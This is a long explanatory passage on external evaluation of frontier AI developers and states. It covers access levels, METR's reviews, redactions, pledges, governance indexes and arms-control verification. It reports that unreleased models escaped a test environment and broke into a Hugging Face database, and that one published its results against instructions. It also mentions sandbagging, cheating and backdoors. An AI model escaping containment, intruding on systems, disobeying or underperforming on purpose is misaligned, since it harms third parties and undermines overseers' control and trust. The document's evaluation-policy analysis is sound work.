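Assessors who test through a public interface can't examine models that the public never gets. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. In one, non-public versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the other, an unreleased model posted its benchmark results online despite an instruction to keep them private.

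A version of a model without filters or refusal training shows what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. Visible reasoning helps explain why a model failed a task, since a model that can't do the task and one that underperforms on purpose may give the same answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning during the evaluation of that OpenAI model. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating.

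*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* classes all of this as black-box access, because the assessor still only sends prompts and reads text. Assessors can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and even the right prompt may not produce a dangerous answer every time. If a model gives that answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, an assessor who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it.

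Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internals, which can include the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. If a dangerous answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the probability that the model gives it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001. The assessor can work this out from a single run, but only for an answer they have already thought of. Grey-box access can also let the assessor train the model further on their own data, which shows what a modified copy might do.

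White-box access lets the assessor inspect and change everything that happens inside the model, which can reveal abilities and hidden behaviours that prompting misses. For example, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) is very hard to find by prompting, even with the full training data.

None of these methods shows what the company did, so the assessor also needs to see documents and talk to people. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. An outsider needs internal data to check whether a model has reached a published threshold.

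Staff can explain how a company works in practice, although their answers are often hard to interpret. In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic employees estimated that its newest model made them around 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

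Researchers can more easily notice missing information and ask for it when they are on site. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data.

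| Access | Claim it can support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product behaved this way in our tests | Unreleased models, and abilities behind the filters |
| No filters or refusal training | The model can do this if its safeguards fail | Abilities that the prompts didn't draw out |
| Visible reasoning | The model probably wasn't holding back or cheating | Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer |
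| Token probabilities, further training | This answer is this likely; a modified copy can do this | Behaviour that nobody thought to look for |
| Full internals | We searched for hidden behaviour and found none | How the company uses and protects the model |
| Internal documents | The company ran this test on this date with this result | Whether the documents are complete |
| Staff interviews | Staff describe the practice this way | Topics the company excludes, and honest mistakes |
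| Presence on site | We followed up on gaps in the records | Whatever the company keeps off limits |

The assessor also needs enough time to use the access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got one week. That is enough time to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but rarely enough to build new tests or repeat failed ones. A drawback of a longer period is that the developer may change the model before releasing it.

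### Access levels and assurance levels

*Expanding External Access* combines access to the model and information about it into three access levels. The information covers training data, how the company deploys the model, and the company's own tests and safeguards. The table uses the tests as the example.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the company's own tests | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
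| AL1 | Black-box | Statements about the results, such as whether any of them conflict | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Full reports and transcripts | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

With AL1, an assessor can report a dangerous ability they find, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model lacks it. They also have to trust the company on everything they didn't test. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could have checked this with the full reports that AL3 provides. AL2 gives a better idea of the worst a modified model could do, and AL3 gives the best support for a claim that something is absent.

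Brundage and colleagues use a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet, and only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

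The AL and AAL scales are easy to mix up. An auditor could have AL3 access to a company's flagship model and still be unable to assess its other systems or its management. A comparison should therefore give both levels beside each result. If company A had an AAL-1 audit and company B an AAL-2 audit, B may have more known problems simply because its auditors saw more.

The date of an audit also matters. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to withdraw a finding once its assumptions no longer hold. An audit of A from March and one of B from October may describe different stages of the technology.

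### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer than most work to examining several rivals in the same depth. METR assessed whether AI agents used inside the four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered whole companies from 16 February to 16 March 2026, so it didn't depend on when any of them released a product.

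Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. Each also provided non-public information about the model's abilities, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR says it had more direct access to such information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations.

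The companies could not veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before it planned to publish and made minor changes based on their comments. This was an improvement on earlier agreements, which required METR to submit certain reports to companies for approval.

But any company could leave without the public finding out, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently have read METR's conclusions about it and then left. Readers can't tell whether any did, so they can't treat a company's absence from the public report as a bad sign. If six companies had joined, METR had found a serious problem at three of them, and two of those three had left, the public report would have shown a serious problem at one company in four instead of one in two.

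Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

METR also tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the terms of the exercise and smaller decisions during it.

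METR had some of the best material anyone had for a fair comparison of four leading developers, but it published a conclusion about all four together. A buyer or regulator can learn from the report how serious the risk was in the industry, but not which of the four companies controlled it best. When developers give access voluntarily, an assessor may have to give up comparing them in order to get it.

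This was probably a good trade for METR's purpose. METR could warn about the whole industry without ranking companies, and a company that expected to come last might have refused to take part. The ranking would then have covered only companies that expected to do well. METR stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

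An assessor who wants to compare companies should agree with them on what will be published before seeing any evidence. The agreement could let companies keep the evidence confidential but require a published answer to each criterion, including "the company did not show us this". It could also require a public list of the companies that joined, so that readers could see if one later left.

Evaluators' ordinary confidentiality rules also restrict comparison. METR (2026) tells staff in its confidentiality policy not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. Staff may make specific claims, such as that one company's model did better than another's on a set of tasks. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company is anywhere near a certain ability. These rules are reasonable for an organisation that companies trust with their secrets,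 but they limit informal comparisons by the people who have seen the most of several companies.

### When only one company is examined closely

METR has examined AI developers unevenly. *Updates*, its list of posts, includes six reviews or tests of Anthropic from March to early November 2026, two of OpenAI and none devoted to Google or Meta. The list omits the joint investigation at OpenAI and a long study of Anthropic published in November, which bring the totals to seven for Anthropic and three for OpenAI.

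The November study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's list, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, the information it saw included test scores for internal models, computing power used for training, staff numbers and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, though Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics.

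METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's own index of test results showed a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, though with considerable uncertainty.

METR has not measured Anthropic's rivals in the same way, so the study does not show that Anthropic is speeding up more than they are, or that it is more reckless. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* points out, the report covers only Anthropic. OpenAI could be accelerating faster or more slowly. A comparison would have to record the figure for every other company as unknown, with wide bounds, rather than assume it is lower.

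An assessor also could not compare METR's figure with an estimate for OpenAI based on public models. A document that Anthropic published with its model Haiku 5.5 had given the acceleration as 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. So even for one company, moving from public to internal evidence changed the result. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The 1.4 is still an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, not its competitors'.

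Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to achieve it and so increase the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

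McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but it would apply equally to a study of OpenAI or Google. If different evaluators examined each company and each company redacted most of the evidence, outsiders could not check whether the evaluators had applied the same standard. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so two careful teams might reach different conclusions from similar data.

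Scrutiny can bring a company bad publicity that a less open rival avoids, but it also gives the company a chance to improve its documents. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and the second covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make.

### Keeping secrets from competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators who work inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to people who spoke to Reuters in October 2026. *Expanding External Access* notes that someone who reviews several companies may pass on know-how without meaning to, for example by asking "have you tried doing it this way?"

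Outsiders can also attack the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026, then probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they accessed nothing sensitive.

METR tries to limit what each employee knows. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a company provides an unreleased model, METR gives it a codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can use the model or see its outputs. Staff learn not to say that METR lacks access to a particular model, because someone could work out by elimination which models it has.

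Auditors can also read sensitive documents in a secure room on the company's premises, use accounts that expire automatically, and have every file they open logged. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could summarize it for the auditors. For white-box tests, the evaluator can send instructions to the model through an interface while the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers.

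Companies and evaluators have also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Using a separate team for each company protects secrets, but differences in scores may then come from the teams rather than the companies. To check, the organiser could give both teams the same invented case and see whether they score it alike. A third group could then compare the score sheets without seeing either company's secrets.

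Redactions cause a more basic conflict, because the information a company most wants to protect may be what readers need to judge the risk. METR addresses this by publishing a redaction statement, which can disclose whether the company used its right to redact and whether any finding depends significantly on the hidden information. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that, except where noted, nothing it had to leave out was important to its conclusions. For the November study of Anthropic, it reported that most of the best evidence was missing. Readers can therefore rely more on the public evidence in the first report than in the second.

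The statement still depends on the evaluator's judgement and its willingness to risk an argument with the company. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, but also that fear of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, so that someone outside the evaluation could check whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

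### Pledges and legal duties in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

Anthropic and OpenAI were at first less generous in the negotiations that followed. Reuters reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, but that by 8 October talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, saying that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it didn't seek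 approval over full reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

A week later, Anthropic announced three tiers of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
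- The third tier has similar publication rights and access close to that of an employee.

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. However careful SecureBio is, a favourable report from it would be weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could have withheld an unfavourable one.

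Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding were still unsettled in October. It also notes that Anthropic and Accenture already had a business partnership, which raises questions about Accenture's independence.

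The pledges also don't bind any other developer. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, has more signatories. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the accord is voluntary, fits on one page and doesn't set out how the reviews should work. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter with minimum conditions, including broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation, but no company has to accept them.

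Legal duties are developing separately. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's approach includes a registry of auditors. A registry can help people find qualified auditors, but doesn't by itself ensure that two auditors see the same evidence. Annual audits would give outsiders regular results for each company covered, but the results would be comparable only if the auditors asked the same questions and had similar access. The EU's code already commits developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means in practice. The three access levels are one proposal for defining it.

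None of these arrangements sets one standard for all developers. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that agreeing on access would solve only part of the problem. According to Cotra, companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor at one company might therefore check whether a model stayed below a stated limit, while an auditor with the same access at another company might find no such limit.

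## Comparing the rules and institutions of states

Companies at least publish similar kinds of documents, while states can reach the same goal in very different ways. One state may pass a statute, another may have a ministry issue rules for online services, a third may rely on agreements with developers, and a federation may leave the matter to its member states. An assessor who looks for only one kind of law will learn which states have it, but little about what developers have to do in each place.

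Enforcement is harder to see than legal text because regulators keep many filings, inspections and warnings confidential. Most comparisons also leave out military and intelligence uses. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) studies how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of advanced AI. It calls military AI an important part of the subject but doesn't examine it. A good score in most comparisons therefore reflects a state's civilian rules, not how its armed forces use AI.

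States also use AI themselves, and a government can be strict with companies but lax with its own ministries. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Index on Responsible AI* that only 18% of 135 countries require disclosure of the AI systems the government uses. A comparison of states therefore needs separate criteria for the rules that apply to companies and those that apply to the state's own systems.

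### Asking what a rule does

An assessor can compare rules that differ in form by starting with their function. The assessor first asks whether a developer must test a model before release, report serious incidents and admit inspectors, and whether it faces a penalty if it doesn't. The assessor then looks in each state for whatever instrument imposes these requirements.

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, so it would get nothing on the criterion "has an AI act", even though its AI Security Institute tests advanced models. According to the World Internet Conference, the institute's first trends report drew on research on more than 30 systems. The institute therefore performs part of the testing function, but only while developers cooperate. A statute that requires tests also covers developers that do not cooperate, and the score should reflect that difference.

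A rule's coverage and durability also matter. California's SB 53 is a state law, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. In a comparison of how states control the most advanced models, the share of leading developers a rule covers is more informative than the share of the country's territory. A US president can repeal an executive order alone, while undoing a statute usually takes another vote by the legislature.

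Each function then gets three scores:

- **Text** is what the rule demands, of whom, and from what date.
- **Capacity** is whether a public body has the staff, money, technical skill and legal powers to apply the rule.
- **Enforcement** is what that body has done, such as inspections, refusals and fines.

The assessor should report the scores for text, capacity and enforcement side by side rather than average them. If a state scores 100 for text, 20 for capacity and 0 for enforcement, its average is 40, which looks moderately good even though a developer there could ignore the rule in practice.

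The table shows each state's rules and institutions as of late 2026. "Open" marks a point that an assessor would still have to settle by reading the statute or asking the regulator, so it doesn't count for or against a state.

| Regime | Testing before release | Reporting serious incidents | Access for inspectors | Penalties | Visible capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and code of practice | Required for the most capable general-purpose models | Required for the same models | The European Commission can demand access to a model | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | AI Office in the Commission; technical staffing open |
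| US federal practice | Voluntary, through CAISI | No general AI duty | By agreement | None for skipping tests | CAISI's testing team |
| California: SB 53 | Developers publish summaries of their risk assessments | Required | Open | Up to $1 million per violation | No register of covered companies |
| New York: RAISE Act, from 2027 | Open | Required | Open | Civil penalties | Register of covered companies |
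| Illinois: SB 315 | Open | Open | Annual audits from 2028 | Open | Open |
| China: filing, labelling and service rules | Security assessment and filing for public services that could influence opinion | Required under incident-reporting rules | Regulators can inspect and ask about training data and algorithms | Under existing cybersecurity and data laws | Open |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary, through the AI Security Institute | No general AI duty | By agreement | None for skipping tests | The institute's testing team |

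An enforcement column would read "open" in every row. To fill it in, an assessor would need to know how many developers each regulator inspected, what it found and what followed. Most of that information would have to come from the regulators.

"Required" also covers very different duties. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, including its most dangerous abilities. China's rules apply mainly to services offered to the public, so a model that a company uses only internally may not need a filing. The US federal memoranda on AI that the World Internet Conference lists cover government agencies' own use of AI. They are evidence about the state as a user of AI and don't bind OpenAI or Google.

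The choice of functions also affects the result. China has detailed rules on labelling AI-generated content, and in 2026 it added rules for chatbots that imitate people. Neither counts in this table, because none of the four questions is about deception. An assessor mainly worried about fake videos would add one, and China would look stronger.

### Law on paper and law in use

Two recent studies tried to find out whether states apply their rules. Adams and colleagues looked for evidence of implementation wherever a country had an active policy on one of the topics they studied. They found it in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in developing countries.

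Even these figures overstate implementation, because they count training courses. A course can help officials do their jobs, but it doesn't stop a developer from releasing an untested model. Courses and workshops were the most common activity, with examples in 70 countries. Only 28 countries had set up an independent oversight body, and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation.

The World Internet Conference set a stricter rule, under which adopting a measure doesn't count as implementing it. A country reaches the top tier for its laws only if a regulator has also penalised, banned or otherwise ruled on a specific AI product. Of the 24 countries, 16 had fairly stable arrangements for writing and updating standards, but only seven had fairly stable organisation and resources for governing AI, and only six had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

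Penalty counts are hard to interpret as a measure of enforcement. A regulator may have issued no penalties because companies comply, because it never inspected them, or because it settles cases privately. Suppose states A and B each have 20 developers. A inspects 10, finds four in breach and fines all four, while B inspects one and finds nothing wrong. An assessor should report that A inspected 50% of its developers and acted on every breach it found, while B inspected 5%, which is too few to draw conclusions about the other 19. Reporting only four violations in A and none in B would leave out this difference in inspections.

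EU law is also hard to count by country. Adams and colleagues credit the AI Act to each of the 21 EU countries in their index. That one law accounts for 51 of the 76 cases worldwide in which a topic gained binding rules since the previous edition. But they look for implementation only at the national level, and the Commission supervises general-purpose models under the Act. If the Commission fined a developer, the fine would not be counted for any of the 21 countries.

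### Four indexes, four orders

The AGILE Index ranks countries on how well they govern AI. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 countries with 43 indicators in 17 dimensions, grouped into four equally weighted pillars: the level of AI development, the governance environment, governance instruments such as strategies and laws, and governance effectiveness. Chinese public funds paid for the work.

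China came first and the United States second. The index is based on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development", but its formula adds the two together instead of comparing them, so a country with more patents, researchers and supercomputers gets a higher score even if its rules stay the same. High-income countries average 55 overall (48, 71, 58 and 43 on the four pillars), and the others average 45 (24, 72, 38 and 46). Without the first pillar, development, the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 5.

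Some indicators also depend on values that a reader may not share. Public trust in AI raises a country's score, although distrust can be reasonable where companies behave badly. Zeng and colleagues subtract points for documented AI incidents, and 27% of those in 2024 were in the United States. Part of that share will reflect how much AI Americans use and how closely the press covers it. Other indicators don't distinguish between the countries. All 40 have a national AI strategy, so they all get full marks for it.

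If a country has no current or earlier figure for an item, Zeng and colleagues use its score on related items instead, which has much the same effect as leaving the item out.

#### Why the United States and China changed places

The United States ranked ahead of China in the first edition, published in 2024. Zeng and colleagues say the United States fell to second place mainly because of its more lenient approach to AI legislation. They cite the repeal of Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI, which they say left the country with only draft legislation and so lowered its score. They attribute China's rise to more consistent policies.

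The direction of the change is clear, but the explanation is hard to confirm. The scoring rules give 100 points for a comprehensive national AI law in force, 50 for a draft and 0 for neither, and executive orders count as law. But the report's appendix lists the United States as an example of a country with a law in force and others in preparation, which earns 100. The example may be left over from before the repeal, or the score may never have changed.

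This indicator would also have little effect on the total. It is one of three in its dimension, which is one of seven in its pillar, which is one of four pillars. A drop from 100 to 50 therefore lowers the total by 50/(3 × 7 × 4), or about 0.6 points, before any rescaling. That could change the two countries' order only if they were already almost level or if other scores moved as well.

The index also grew from 14 countries to 40 and from 39 indicators to 43. Many scores depend on a country's distance from the average of all the countries, so adding 26 countries can change a country's score even if nothing has changed there. To isolate the effect of the repeal, someone would have to recalculate the 2025 index, changing only the American score on that indicator back to its old value.

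The exclusion of state and provincial laws will matter more in later editions. If the rules stay the same, the acts in California, New York and Illinois would not raise the United States' score for a national AI law.

#### A narrower index and two based on rights

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (February 2025) applies the AGILE approach to safety alone. It assesses 40 countries on six pillars, including the governance environment for AI safety and national institutions devoted to it. These measures are more relevant to a regulator or negotiator than a count of patents. But the index is the oldest of the four, and it can't show how any state has applied the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply only in August 2025.

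Adams and colleagues base their index on human rights. Government policy counts for 60% of the score, the work of civil society organisations for 10%, and background conditions such as the rule of law, labour rights and access to public information for 30%. They then deduct up to about a tenth for credible reports that the government uses AI in unacceptable ways, such as social scoring or mass biometric surveillance. The data end in September 2025. Norway came first with 75 points out of 100, the United States was 27th with 53, and China was 42nd with 44.

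Before deductions, the United States scores about 9 points higher than China overall, and more than 7 of those points come from background conditions. The two countries are level on government policy (51.1 and 50.9), so they are effectively tied if only the rules are compared. Readers who think a safety rule is worth little without independent courts will want to include the background conditions.

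On the Trust and Safety dimension, China is ahead with 64.2 points to 59.2, as are Nigeria (63.5) and Pakistan (61.2). It covers policies on security, redress, impact assessments and AI-assisted misinformation, along with conditions such as data and consumer protection. It doesn't measure whether anyone in the country can test an advanced model for dangerous abilities, so a negotiator shouldn't read it as a ranking of that capacity.

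Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their deductions for government misuse may be biased against more transparent countries, where misuse is easier to detect. Judging by the published scores, the Netherlands lost 10%, as much as China, while Myanmar and Saudi Arabia lost only 4%, though investigating the government is far more dangerous in Myanmar than in the Netherlands. Without its deduction, the Netherlands would have come first instead of fifth.

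The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit, judges national policies by democratic values. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) ranked Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom highest among 80 countries. The United States ranked in the middle in the April 2026 edition. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that it may have ranked that high only because its states passed laws while the White House turned towards deregulation. Those same state laws would earn the country no credit in another index.

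| Country | Zeng and colleagues (40 countries) | Adams and colleagues (135 countries) | CAIDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1st | 42nd | Outside the leading five (2025) |
| United States | 2nd | 27th | Middle of the field (2026) |
| United Kingdom | Strong on all four pillars | 7th | Among the leading five (2025) |
| Netherlands | Second of three tiers | 5th | Among the leading five (2025) |
| South Korea | Strong rules, weaker on AI research | 37th | Among the leading five (2025) |
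| Singapore | Strong on all four pillars | 40th | Outside the leading five (2025) |

The ranks come from groups of different sizes, so 27th of 135 isn't necessarily worse than 2nd of 40. The order within each column is a better guide. China leads the United States in one column and trails it by 15 places in the next. South Korea may rank low in the second column partly because its AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026, after the data ended.

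An assessor using one of these indexes to make a decision should look at the indicators relevant to the question and ignore the total score. The World Internet Conference report, which shares several writers with the AGILE Index, presents its results in a way that suits this use, giving each country a tier on each of 22 topics without combining the tiers into an overall score.

### From strict law to safe companies

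Strict law at home does not necessarily make a company safe. Mistral, which is based in the EU, came last in the AI Safety Index. The AI Act also gives buyers no reason to prefer a European supplier, because it applies to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. If the law improves conduct, it should do so at OpenAI and Google as well.

The Act's requirements also vary by company. Developers of the most capable models have the heaviest duties, and developers of many open models are exempt from some of the paperwork. A developer of smaller open-weight models can therefore obey the law and still do much less than the index gives credit for. Developers give regulators much of what the law requires, while the index is based mostly on public evidence. Timing also affects the comparison, because the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

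So Mistral's last place doesn't show that the law has failed. To measure the law's effect, an assessor would have to know what Mistral would have done without it. The usual approach is to compare how covered companies change after a duty begins with how other companies change over the same period. If the share that report incidents rises from 40% to 60% among covered companies and from 40% to 55% among the others, the law probably accounts for about 5 points of the 20-point increase. It is hard to find a comparison group for the AI Act because most leading developers want to sell in Europe.

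Lax law is an equally unreliable sign that a company's practices are lax. Where testing is voluntary, a company may still test thoroughly because its customers insist on it or it fears lawsuits. Lax law is a reason to examine the company's own evidence more closely, but it shouldn't lower the company's grade by itself.

### From unpublished policies to missing practice

When companies report privately to a regulator, the lack of a published safety policy is weaker evidence that they lack safety practices. A Chinese developer that has filed a security assessment has already told the authorities something about its tests, and may see little reason to tell the public. Its lack of a published policy is then more like the undescribed jailbreak defence than the missing whistleblowing policy.

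The filing doesn't prove good practice either, because an assessment of whether a chatbot produces banned content gives little evidence of whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. An assessor can therefore record that the company filed, if a public register shows it, and mark the test for dangerous abilities as not disclosed.

The World Internet Conference also warns in its notes that failing to find evidence doesn't mean a country lacks the arrangement, but it still records "No" in such cases and assigns tiers on that basis. Countries with few accessible official websites may therefore be better prepared than their tiers suggest, so the tiers are best read as lower bounds.

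Like some Chinese filings, the quarterly summaries of internal risks that California and New York provide for are confidential. The test of exchanging the names works here as it does for companies. An assessor who assumes that a confidential American summary reflects real work has to assume the same of a confidential Chinese filing, or give a reason that would apply to both.

Direct questions can sometimes settle the matter, as Z.ai's answer about outside tests did. Regulators could help without revealing any company's secrets by publishing how many filings they received, sent back and refused. If a regulator had accepted all of several hundred filings without asking for any changes, the requirement would probably be a formality. A completed filing would be better evidence of practice if the regulator had sent half of them back, even if its contents stayed secret.

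## Verifying what a rival state does

A state that limits its own AI will want to know whether its rival is doing the same. A regulator can order a company to open its records, but a government cannot order a rival state to do so, and the rival has military as well as commercial reasons to refuse. Arms control negotiators have long faced this problem, and their experience shows when states will let each other check compliance.

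### The transparency and security dilemma

An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement. But an inspector who searches a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. A deal saves both the cost of an arms race, and the watching state can use these savings, *S*, to reward the other for complying. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and τ the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Let *G* be what success is worth compared with being caught, and *k* the cost of trying. If we ignore the discount for later payoffs, the deal deters cheating when

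(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose λ is 10%, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. The left side is then 1 + 9τ and the right side is 5, so monitoring has to detect at least 44% of attempts. If success were worth 90 instead of 60, monitoring would have to detect at least 78%.

A state can safely open itself to inspection only up to a point, because a rival that learns too much does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. Suppose the most open inspections the state can safely allow would detect 60% of attempts to cheat. A deal is then possible if successful cheating is worth 60, but not if it is worth 90.

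States can avoid the dilemma if they can see enough from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them in the shipyards. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers, so only inspections would have shown who was complying, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. Better technology can also help. Coe and Vaynman argue that improved satellites explain why the SALT I talks succeeded a few years after similar American-Soviet talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964.

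Inspections are also acceptable if they reveal little besides compliance. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. American officials had devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

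Neither solution was available in Iraq. By 1996 the country had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. An assessor who treats every refused inspection as proof of a violation would make the same mistake.

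### What nuclear and chemical inspections offer as precedents

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors compare each state's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves material between visits. This works well for declared material, but before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were regularly visiting its declared sites. The agency later sought wider access, including to places where a state had declared no nuclear material.

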